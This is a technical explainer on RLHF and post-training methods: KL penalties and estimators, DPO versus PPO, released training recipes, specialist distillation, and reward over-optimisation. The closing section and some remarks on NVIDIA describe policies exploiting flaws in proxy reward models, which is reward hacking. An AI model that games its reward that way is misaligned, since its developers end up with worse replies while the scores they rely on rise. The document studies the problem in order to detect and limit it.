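The first estimate is the log-ratio itself. John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, described the second in 2020. Both equal the true divergence on average. In the earlier example, the policy gives replies A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference gives each 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.368 nats.

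| Sampled reply | Probability | $k_1$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.609 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.368 |

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that many training frameworks use $k_3$ because it is never negative. $k_3$ is also much less noisy than $k_1$ when the two policies are close. If the policy gave A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation would be 0.199 for $k_1$ and 0.005 for $k_3$. At 0.9 and 0.1, this advantage disappears, because $r$ becomes large whenever the policy samples something it has made rare.

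### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

A trainer can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as PPO does for language models, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. The two methods produce different gradients, even with the same estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works through the combinations of estimator and placement.

Changing the policy affects the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways. It changes the value of $k$ for each reply, and it changes how often the policy samples each reply. The true gradient needs both parts:

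$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla \ln \pi].$$

When the KL penalty is in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled replies as fixed, so it computes only the part of the gradient that comes from changes in each reply's KL estimate. Moving the penalty into the reward gives only the other part, which comes from changes in how likely each reply is, because a policy gradient treats the reward as a fixed number. If the omitted part isn't zero, the gradient is wrong even when the estimator's average is exactly right.

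For $k_1$, the first part averages to zero because a policy's probabilities sum to 1. Placing $k_1$ in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while placing it in the loss adds noise but no penalty.

The two-reply example shows how much the results can differ. Let $p$ be the policy's probability for A, currently 0.9. At this value, the divergence rises with $p$ at a rate of $\ln 9$, or 2.20, so a correct penalty pushes $p$ back towards 0.5 with that strength. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training language models.

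| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Effect on $p$ | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 2.20 | Correct push towards 0.5 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | None on average | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −2.25 | Push away from 0.5 | Collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 4.44 | Push towards 0.5, twice as strong | Stable |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty in this example pushes the policy further from the reference model. The policy has made B rare, so $k_3$ is large when it samples B. This lowers the reward for B, and training makes B rarer still. The gradients from $k_3$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss add up to the correct 2.20, so putting the same estimate in both places also works.

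With $k_3$ in the loss, training follows the gradient of the *forward* KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ at each token, instead of the usual *reverse* divergence. The forward divergence is high when the policy rarely produces tokens that the reference often produces, while the reverse is high when the policy often produces tokens that are rare under the reference. DeepSeek-R1 used $k_3$ in the loss, so its penalty mainly preserved the reference policy's common behavior.

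### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with RLOO, using four values of beta from 0.05 to 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every value. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four values. The penalty should have made no difference on average, but it added noise, which probably caused the instability.

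Both remaining combinations trained steadily, and both did better with a lower beta. At a beta of 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward beat $k_3$ in the loss, which is the arrangement GRPO uses. For Qwen, the relative gain was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. Llama's gain was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on the sciences (3.7%).

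Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use the unbiased combination by default. There is strong evidence that $k_3$ in the reward is harmful. The comparison between the two stable methods is less clear, because the same beta doesn't restrain the policy equally in both. The push from $k_3$ in the loss is twice as strong in the two-reply example, and the forward divergence stayed lower with it in their measurements. Since weaker penalties helped throughout, part of $k_1$'s advantage may come from holding the policy back less. Comparing the methods at equal divergence would settle this.

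For reasoning models, Zhang and Ba recommend putting the penalty in the loss, not the reward. With the penalty in the reward, each token is also penalized for the divergence of all the tokens after it, so in a response of thousands of tokens, an early token's penalty depends mostly on what the policy wrote later. In the loss, each token is penalized only for its own divergence. Zhang and Ba also correct the estimator so that it gives the reverse-KL gradient at each token. Shah and colleagues' main runs capped responses at 1,024 tokens and didn't include a corrected estimator of this kind. Both groups agree that GRPO's usual penalty has a different gradient from the penalty in its stated objective. Whether summing over future tokens helps or hurts probably depends on response length.

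### Lost variety

A policy that moves away from its reference usually gives less varied replies. The optimum formula explains part of this. For any two replies $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring reply relative to the other by about 22,000. A reward model almost never gives two replies exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on a single reply.

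Equal rewards cause a different problem. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.19 and 0.01, and all other answers are wrong. As beta falls towards zero, the probability of a wrong answer also approaches zero, and the probabilities of the two solutions approach 0.95 and 0.05. Their ratio stays at 19 to 1 for every value of beta. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that low penalties and equal verifiable rewards tend to produce a target distribution with little variety, so even a perfect optimiser would lose variety. Switching to forward KL does not reliably help.

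*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the policy cannot collapse, because the optimum gives every reply some probability if the reference does. This is true but of little practical use. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the first example, the worse reply has a probability of 0.0002, so users would hardly ever see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward term itself. On this view, the KL penalty only resists that pressure, and only if developers tune it carefully.

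Both this paper and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, change the reward instead of relying on the penalty. The first divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy gives it, which favours rare successes. The second describes a method called MARA, which raises the reward of good replies to which the reference model gives low probability. The rarer of the two solutions above needs a bonus of $\beta \ln 19$ to become as probable as the other. That is 0.29 at $\beta = 0.1$ and only 0.003 at $\beta = 0.001$, so a very small correction to the reward can have a large effect on variety. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, MARA increased variety without lowering quality.

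Some loss of variety is harmless or even welcome, because some questions, such as what a country's capital is, need only one answer. Meta sampled 25 responses from versions of Llama 2-Chat to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, at a range of temperatures. After RLHF, the responses to factual prompts became much more alike, even at high temperatures, while those to creative prompts kept more of their variety.

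The loss matters more when a user or a training run draws many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how training on verifiable rewards often raises the accuracy of a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving each one within ten attempts. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, but its average ten-attempt success rate falls from 97% to 50%.

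### Lost skills

Training on a new task can also damage abilities that the task doesn't use. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following and coding. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the GRPO models, which were trained without a KL penalty, kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost a good deal of theirs.

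They propose drift as the explanation. The further a model had moved from its starting point, measured by forward KL divergence on the new task, the more it had forgotten of the old ones. A developer could therefore estimate forgetting without testing every old skill. GRPO drifted less because it learns from replies the policy already gives, while SFT can pull the model towards answers it would never have written.

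Two further experiments support this. In one, training only on the policy's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did, so the source of the replies mattered more than learning from failures. In the other, a small image-classification task, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the model least and used them for SFT. That model forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

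How well divergence predicts forgetting is less certain. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image task, which is the figure Lambert quotes, but 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO drifted less and forgot less than SFT, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. It estimated divergence from 100 examples, which would have added noise and weakened the correlation. On present evidence, a sharp rise in KL divergence is a good reason to rerun old benchmarks, but they are still worth running when divergence is low.

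### Training without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes plain PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL term. Its model started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model as a DeepSeek-R1-Zero experiment and scored higher on two mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science, with a tenth of the training steps. This shows that a penalty wasn't necessary, but the effect of dropping it is unclear because the two runs differed in other ways, including the algorithm. The developers of DAPO, another open training system from 2025, argued for removing the penalty to let the policy explore more widely and to save memory, since a run without it doesn't need a reference model.

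In a more direct comparison, Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and the run with no KL penalty did best.

Verifiable rewards make a weak penalty much safer. A pass-or-fail test gives every correct answer the same reward, so as beta approaches zero, the target becomes the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. Filtering the reference's samples with a verifier produces the same policy, which has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policy that is always correct. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, that divergence is only $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. With a learned reward model, the target instead moves towards whichever reply scores highest, and that reply may score highly because of an error in the reward model.

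When beta is zero, the objective scores the correct policy nearest the starting model no higher than one that repeats a single correct solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, policy-gradient training still reaches the nearest one. Their proof assumes that any mixture of two achievable policies is also achievable, which may not be true of a neural network, and it covers only training on replies sampled from the current policy.

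That last condition often fails in large runs. To keep their hardware busy, developers let some GPUs generate replies while others update the policy, so the replies come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained with replies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates out of date, and runs without a penalty became unstable. A small penalty ($\beta = 0.005$) stabilized them, with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, sees developers returning to the penalty. They usually set beta to zero when training on mathematics with a single response per problem, as Mistral did for Magistral, but they are bringing the penalty back for agents that work through long tasks, including Composer 2 from the coding company Cursor.

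## Choosing and ordering the methods

Rejection sampling and PPO can both improve a policy against the same reward model, and Meta used both for Llama 2-Chat. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model, is a third option. Developers have combined these methods in many orders, and a few studies have compared them on the same data.

### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues compare rejection sampling and PPO by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates more replies to each prompt (breadth), while PPO samples them from a more up-to-date policy (depth).

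Suppose a developer can generate 102,400 replies, the number in Meta's shortest PPO runs. PPO can use them on 102,400 prompts over 200 iterations, updating the policy after each one. A single round of rejection sampling with 16 replies per prompt covers only 6,400 prompts, and the same policy generates every reply. If the developer splits the work into ten rounds of 640 prompts, ten successive policies generate the replies. With 200 rounds, each round has 32 prompts and 512 replies, the size of one of Meta's PPO iterations, and the replies come from as many successive policies as in PPO.

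Touvron and colleagues call the differences between rejection sampling and PPO "less pronounced" when the model is updated in repeated rounds. However many rounds there are, rejection sampling still differs from PPO in learning only from the best replies. A method can also have both breadth (several replies per prompt) and depth (sampling from the model as it is updated), as GRPO does.

### Llama 2-Chat's five versions

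Meta trained RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V4 by rejection sampling alone. After that, it applied PPO to the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again.

After V3, Meta added a step called Ghost Attention because its early RLHF models stopped following standing instructions, such as "act as Napoleon", after a few turns. Meta attached an instruction to every user message in a conversation and sampled replies from the latest RLHF model. It then removed the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model on the result, leaving earlier turns out of the loss. The fine-tuned model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

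Llama 2-Chat V3, which was trained without PPO, beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety when judged by Meta's own reward models. Those reward models may favour the policy trained against them. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons.

Touvron and colleagues report no controlled comparison of rejection sampling and PPO at equal compute. Each version also used newer preference data and a better reward model than the last, so progress between versions doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. They don't explain why they used rejection sampling before PPO. A plausible reason is that rejection sampling is robust and quickly removes a policy's worst behaviors, which gives PPO a better starting point.

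### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It builds on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a reply's reward equals $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Any policy therefore defines a reward model, and the shared term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. For a chosen reply $c$ and a rejected reply $r$, this leaves

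$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)}\right).$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.626. It reaches 0.127 when the chosen reply's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 20 nats.

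DPO training needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of preference pairs, and the policy generates no text. In the original test on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO about 57%, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen reply becomes less probable. Log-ratios of −10 for the chosen reply and −30 for the rejected one give the same loss, 0.127, as +10 and −10. When both replies become less probable, other replies must become more probable, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

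*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small counterexample. A reference policy gives replies A and B with probability 0.5 each and never gives C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. Any policy that never gives B minimizes the DPO loss, so one that gives C 90% of the time does as well as one that always gives A. A KL penalty would keep C's probability at zero, because it applies to whatever the policy writes.

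In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight replies, DPO raised the probability of some replies that the data didn't cover, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The counterexample proves that the loss permits such solutions, but how often a large model ends up in one has to be measured.

### DPO and PPO on the same preferences

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same pairs and took prompts from the same dataset. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks, on which the SFT model scored 56.8.

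| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). But the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO scored 6.3 points higher with the best of these datasets than with the worst, and with two of them it scored below the SFT model.

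A larger reward model improved PPO training less than expected from its own test scores. When the reward model picked the best of 16 replies (best-of-n sampling), moving from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the gain over the SFT model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. After PPO training, the same change raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that increase came from school mathematics. A large reward model is therefore more worthwhile for a developer who plans to use best-of-n than for one who plans to use PPO.

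Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with a small reward model and 65.8 with a large one. When they added extra mathematics and coding prompts, PPO's score fell to 58.9. They rank DPO ahead in their summary of this experiment, but PPO scored higher in two of its three settings.

These comparisons use equal amounts of labelled data. PPO also used a reward model, a value model and freshly generated replies, so its 0.7-point lead took a good deal of extra compute. In later runs by Malik and colleagues on Tülu 3 8B, PPO came close to DPO on the same preferences, which also suggests a small gap.

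Xu and colleagues found larger differences. On Anthropic's comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's replies to the DPO model's 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. They also trained on safety data from Dai and colleagues, starting from a Llama 2 7B model with only basic instruction training, whose replies were safe 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5% and DPO to 55.4%.

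Much of DPO's shortfall came from the mismatch between the model and the data. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe replies before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues then had the model write its own replies, labelled them with a reward model and repeated DPO over several rounds. After two rounds the rate was 99.7%. But these models stayed well below PPO on helpfulness, and the procedure needs the reward model and the text generation that DPO was meant to avoid.

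### Tasks with checkable answers

The choice of algorithm seems to matter more when the reward comes from a test or a known answer. In addition to the comparison of rejection sampling with GRPO described earlier, Xiong and colleagues ran PPO and repeated DPO on the same mathematics problems. They tuned each method separately. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
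|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Repeated DPO | 48.8 | – |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Rejection sampling with clipped updates | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Rejection sampling has the same depth as PPO here, but it beats PPO on both models only once it also uses PPO's clipping. Without clipping, correcting for old samples made rejection sampling worse than leaving them uncorrected. Ahmadian and colleagues, however, had found clipping unnecessary in RLHF. Xiong and colleagues suspect that large probability ratios are rare but do serious damage when they occur.

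Without that depth, rejection sampling did much worse than GRPO on Chaudhry's number puzzles. He tuned rejection sampling over 27 runs but used a published recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap. Most of GRPO's advantage came from hard puzzles. The base model solved 29% of them, rejection sampling between 23% and 30%, and GRPO between 41% and 58%, depending on the training prompts.

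GRPO made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, but it did not make new puzzles solvable. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the base model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. The added reliability is a real improvement for a chat model, which usually gets one attempt.

On competitive programming, Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward for passing a problem's tests and used the same tests to label pairs for repeated DPO. The table gives the percentage of introductory problems that each Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

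| Model size | SFT | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

The paper concludes that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases, but the 7B model did slightly worse after PPO than after SFT, and repeated DPO had a marginally higher safety rate on the safety data. On a harder set of problems, the 34B model solved none after ordinary DPO and wrote meaningless code. A score of zero suggests that the training run failed, so it is weak evidence against DPO in general.

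PPO can also make a model much worse, but one bad run doesn't show that the method doesn't work. With batches of 64, the 34B model solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half of what it had solved before. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a moving-average reference policy to 44.4%.

### The order of stages in released recipes

The table below takes the order of methods from the technical reports where they give it. For Llama 3, Tülu 3, Olmo 3, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1, it follows Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert's 2026 conversation with a colleague who was leaving Ai2.

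| Model | Date | Stages in order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | SFT → rejection sampling (V1–V4) → rejection sampling, then PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of: reward model → rejection sampling → SFT → DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Small SFT stage → reinforcement learning on reasoning → SFT on filtered samples → reinforcement learning with rules and reward models |
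| Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | SFT → specialist teachers → distillation into one model |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT → reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | SFT → verifiable rewards → software engineering → RLHF |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Specialist teachers → distillation into one model |
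| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT → verifiable rewards → two rounds of specialist teachers and distillation |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three specialist runs → SFT on their outputs → final reinforcement learning |

Meta dropped PPO after Llama 2. For Llama 3, it used the reward model only to filter replies and DPO for the rest of the preference training. With DeepSeek's R1, SFT became mainly a way to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

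Developers disagree about when to train on preferences. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 do it before training on verifiable rewards, while R1 and Nemotron 3 Super do it at the end. No study in this literature isolates the effect of that choice, but R1's intermediate results show how much a late preference stage can change benchmark scores. R1's last stage combined rule-based rewards with the helpfulness and safety reward models, and raised AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. Accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Both chat benchmarks use a language model as judge, and a language model also labelled DeepSeek's helpfulness pairs, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the two models share.

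DPO has nearly vanished from the largest recipes. Lambert attributes this to the source of the SFT data. Ai2 fine-tunes on text written by other companies' models, which leaves small flaws that DPO can correct, and a developer that uses data from its own models has fewer such flaws. Timbers suspects that fashion also plays a part, since the classic RLHF stage fell out of use in the same way even though it brought large gains for Nemotron 3 Super. Both explanations are informed guesses by people who built such recipes, and neither has been tested.

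### Specialist teachers and distillation

Training one model on mathematics, coding, agent tasks and chat together can improve one skill at the expense of another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this a see-saw effect and proposes multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) as the remedy:

1. The developer fine-tunes a general model, the student.
2. Separate teams train specialist teachers, mostly by reinforcement learning in a single domain.
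3. The student writes its own reply to a prompt, and the trainer sends the reply to the teacher for that domain.
4. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and the student moves towards the teacher's probabilities.

For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $s_t$, the training signal is

$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

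If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. The average advantage over the student's own replies is the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher, so the method is in effect a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference policy. By default, Xiaomi also adds an ordinary reward.

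MOPD has less need to compare several replies to a prompt, because a 10,000-token reply yields 10,000 signals instead of one score. NVIDIA used one reply per prompt in its own version and found no benefit from more (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that goes further and leaves out the reward altogether. It argues that a teacher trained by reinforcement learning already encodes its reward in its probabilities, an idea DPO also relies on. Under a KL penalty, the argument is exact for a teacher that has reached its optimum, because a student that matches it maximises the same penalised reward. Real teachers stop short of the optimum and may have exploited errors in the reward, and the student copies these faults too.

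### How much the student keeps

MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On AIME 2025, for example, the student's score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, above the teacher's 93.9. The results include exceptions to Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student scored 45.4 and the teacher 51.7. The student's score for creative writing, where no specialist was better than the student itself, fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

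NVIDIA reports how much of the gap between student and teacher each benchmark recovered after two rounds.

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (computer terminal) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
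| HLE (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The method works best when the student already writes replies like the teacher's. The teacher for expert questions had learned from a large set of solutions by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student rarely produced anything similar, so the teacher's feedback was of little use. Rejection sampling has the same limit, since it can't train on replies the policy never gives.

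A short warm-up can help. NVIDIA first fine-tuned the student lightly on the teachers' data, because the student and teachers had come from different SFT pipelines. The student scored 46.7 on GDPVal with this step and 35.3 without it, but on HLE the step made almost no difference (26.7 against 26.3).

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. DeepSeek distilled more than ten teachers into V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the single-token signal above is noisy and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek instead compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA tried this and got consistently worse results on some agent benchmarks. It suspects that the teacher's full distribution is unreliable on text the teacher would never have written. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026)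 adds that developers using any version must decide which teacher applies to a prompt and what to do when teachers conflict.

Simpler ways of combining specialists may do nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data matched MOPD, and averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. DeepSeek, however, credits distillation with avoiding the losses it associates with merging weights. Microsoft combined the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 by SFT on their outputs. Lambert and Timbers point out that part of the appeal of specialists is that separate teams can work on separate teachers at the same time.

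### Where preference reward models remain

DeepSeek-V4 no longer uses scalar reward models. For tasks that a rule can't check, DeepSeek writes rubrics, and the policy itself acts as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answers together, and DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Xiaomi also uses a language model with rubrics and reference answers to score helpfulness and safety.

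NVIDIA has kept RLHF but changed its place in training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is the last reinforcement learning stage for the whole model. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA uses it to train one specialist, the chat teacher, and then distills that teacher's behavior into the final model. NVIDIA found that larger policies were better at exploiting weak reward models, so it built a generative reward model from Ultra, which compares two replies and can apply written principles. After each round of RLHF, NVIDIA looks for weaknesses and collects data to address them, much as Meta did with its weekly batches.

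The newer *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar alignment teacher, trained mainly by RLHF with newly collected preference data. The reward model now compares each of the policy's replies with a fixed reply from Google's Gemma 4 31B instead of comparing them with each other.

### A decision guide

The table suggests where to start. The evidence behind it is uneven, and the last row rests mostly on what large developers do.

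| Situation | First choice | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs and a small compute budget | SFT, then DPO | Label the new model's own replies and repeat |
| A good reward model, but no reinforcement learning software | Rejection sampling | More rounds, with fewer prompts in each |
| A good reward model and compute for long runs | Rejection sampling, then PPO or RLOO with a KL penalty | New comparisons from the latest policy |
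| Answers that a rule or test can check | GRPO | PPO with a value model if only small batches are affordable |
| A small model with a stronger relative | SFT on the stronger model's best replies | DPO or a short reinforcement learning run |
| Many domains and several teams | Specialists from one shared SFT model | Compare MOPD with SFT on the specialists' outputs |

Better preference data is usually the first thing to pay for on a limited budget, because it improved Ivison and colleagues' results much more than switching from DPO to PPO did. The choice of training method matters more when problems are hard and their answers can be checked, because GRPO made most of its gains on such problems in Chaudhry's experiment.

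Results at one model size also may not carry over to another. In Xu and colleagues' programming test, PPO scored 0.6 points lower than SFT at 7B, but 2.7 points higher at 13B and 5.8 points higher at 34B. Lambert doubts that an R1-style recipe is worthwhile for models of about 7 to 30 billion parameters, and still recommends DPO to teams building their first recipe.

Whatever the method, the comparison should include the SFT model and one round of rejection sampling as baselines. Both take little compute to produce, and without them it is easy to mistake the poor results of a badly tuned PPO run, like Xu and colleagues' first one, for a limit of the data.

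## Detecting and limiting reward over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the replies get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers can't detect over-optimisation from the reward curve alone, and paying people to judge replies from every checkpoint would be expensive.

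### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard. They scored 100,000 pairs of replies with it and labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and used the gold model only to measure the result.

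One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold model also has faults, since it gave 0.55 to an answer about potholes, the best of 30,000.

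Scores on a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts rise and then fall smoothly. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy (for best-of-n, the usual formula gives the divergence from $n$). With the initial policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fit the averages:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b \ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, and for RL it is $a - b - b\ln d$.

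| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

(One caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With made-up coefficients of $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.16$, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and takes about 1,400 samples. For RL, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$ (also made up), it peaks at 0.90 when $d = 4.48$, or 20 nats. The gold score falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at 7.4 times for RL.

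Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The RL formula can't hold very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

### What delays the decline

Larger reward models raised the peak and moved it to a higher KL divergence. For RL, $a$ was almost the same at every reward model size, while $b$ fell steadily as size increased. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, a modest reduction can have a large effect on the peak. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.55.

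More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but one epoch on 8,000 improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. In NVIDIA's later experience, however, larger policies were better at exploiting weak reward models. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so NVIDIA's experience is the safer guide for a large model.

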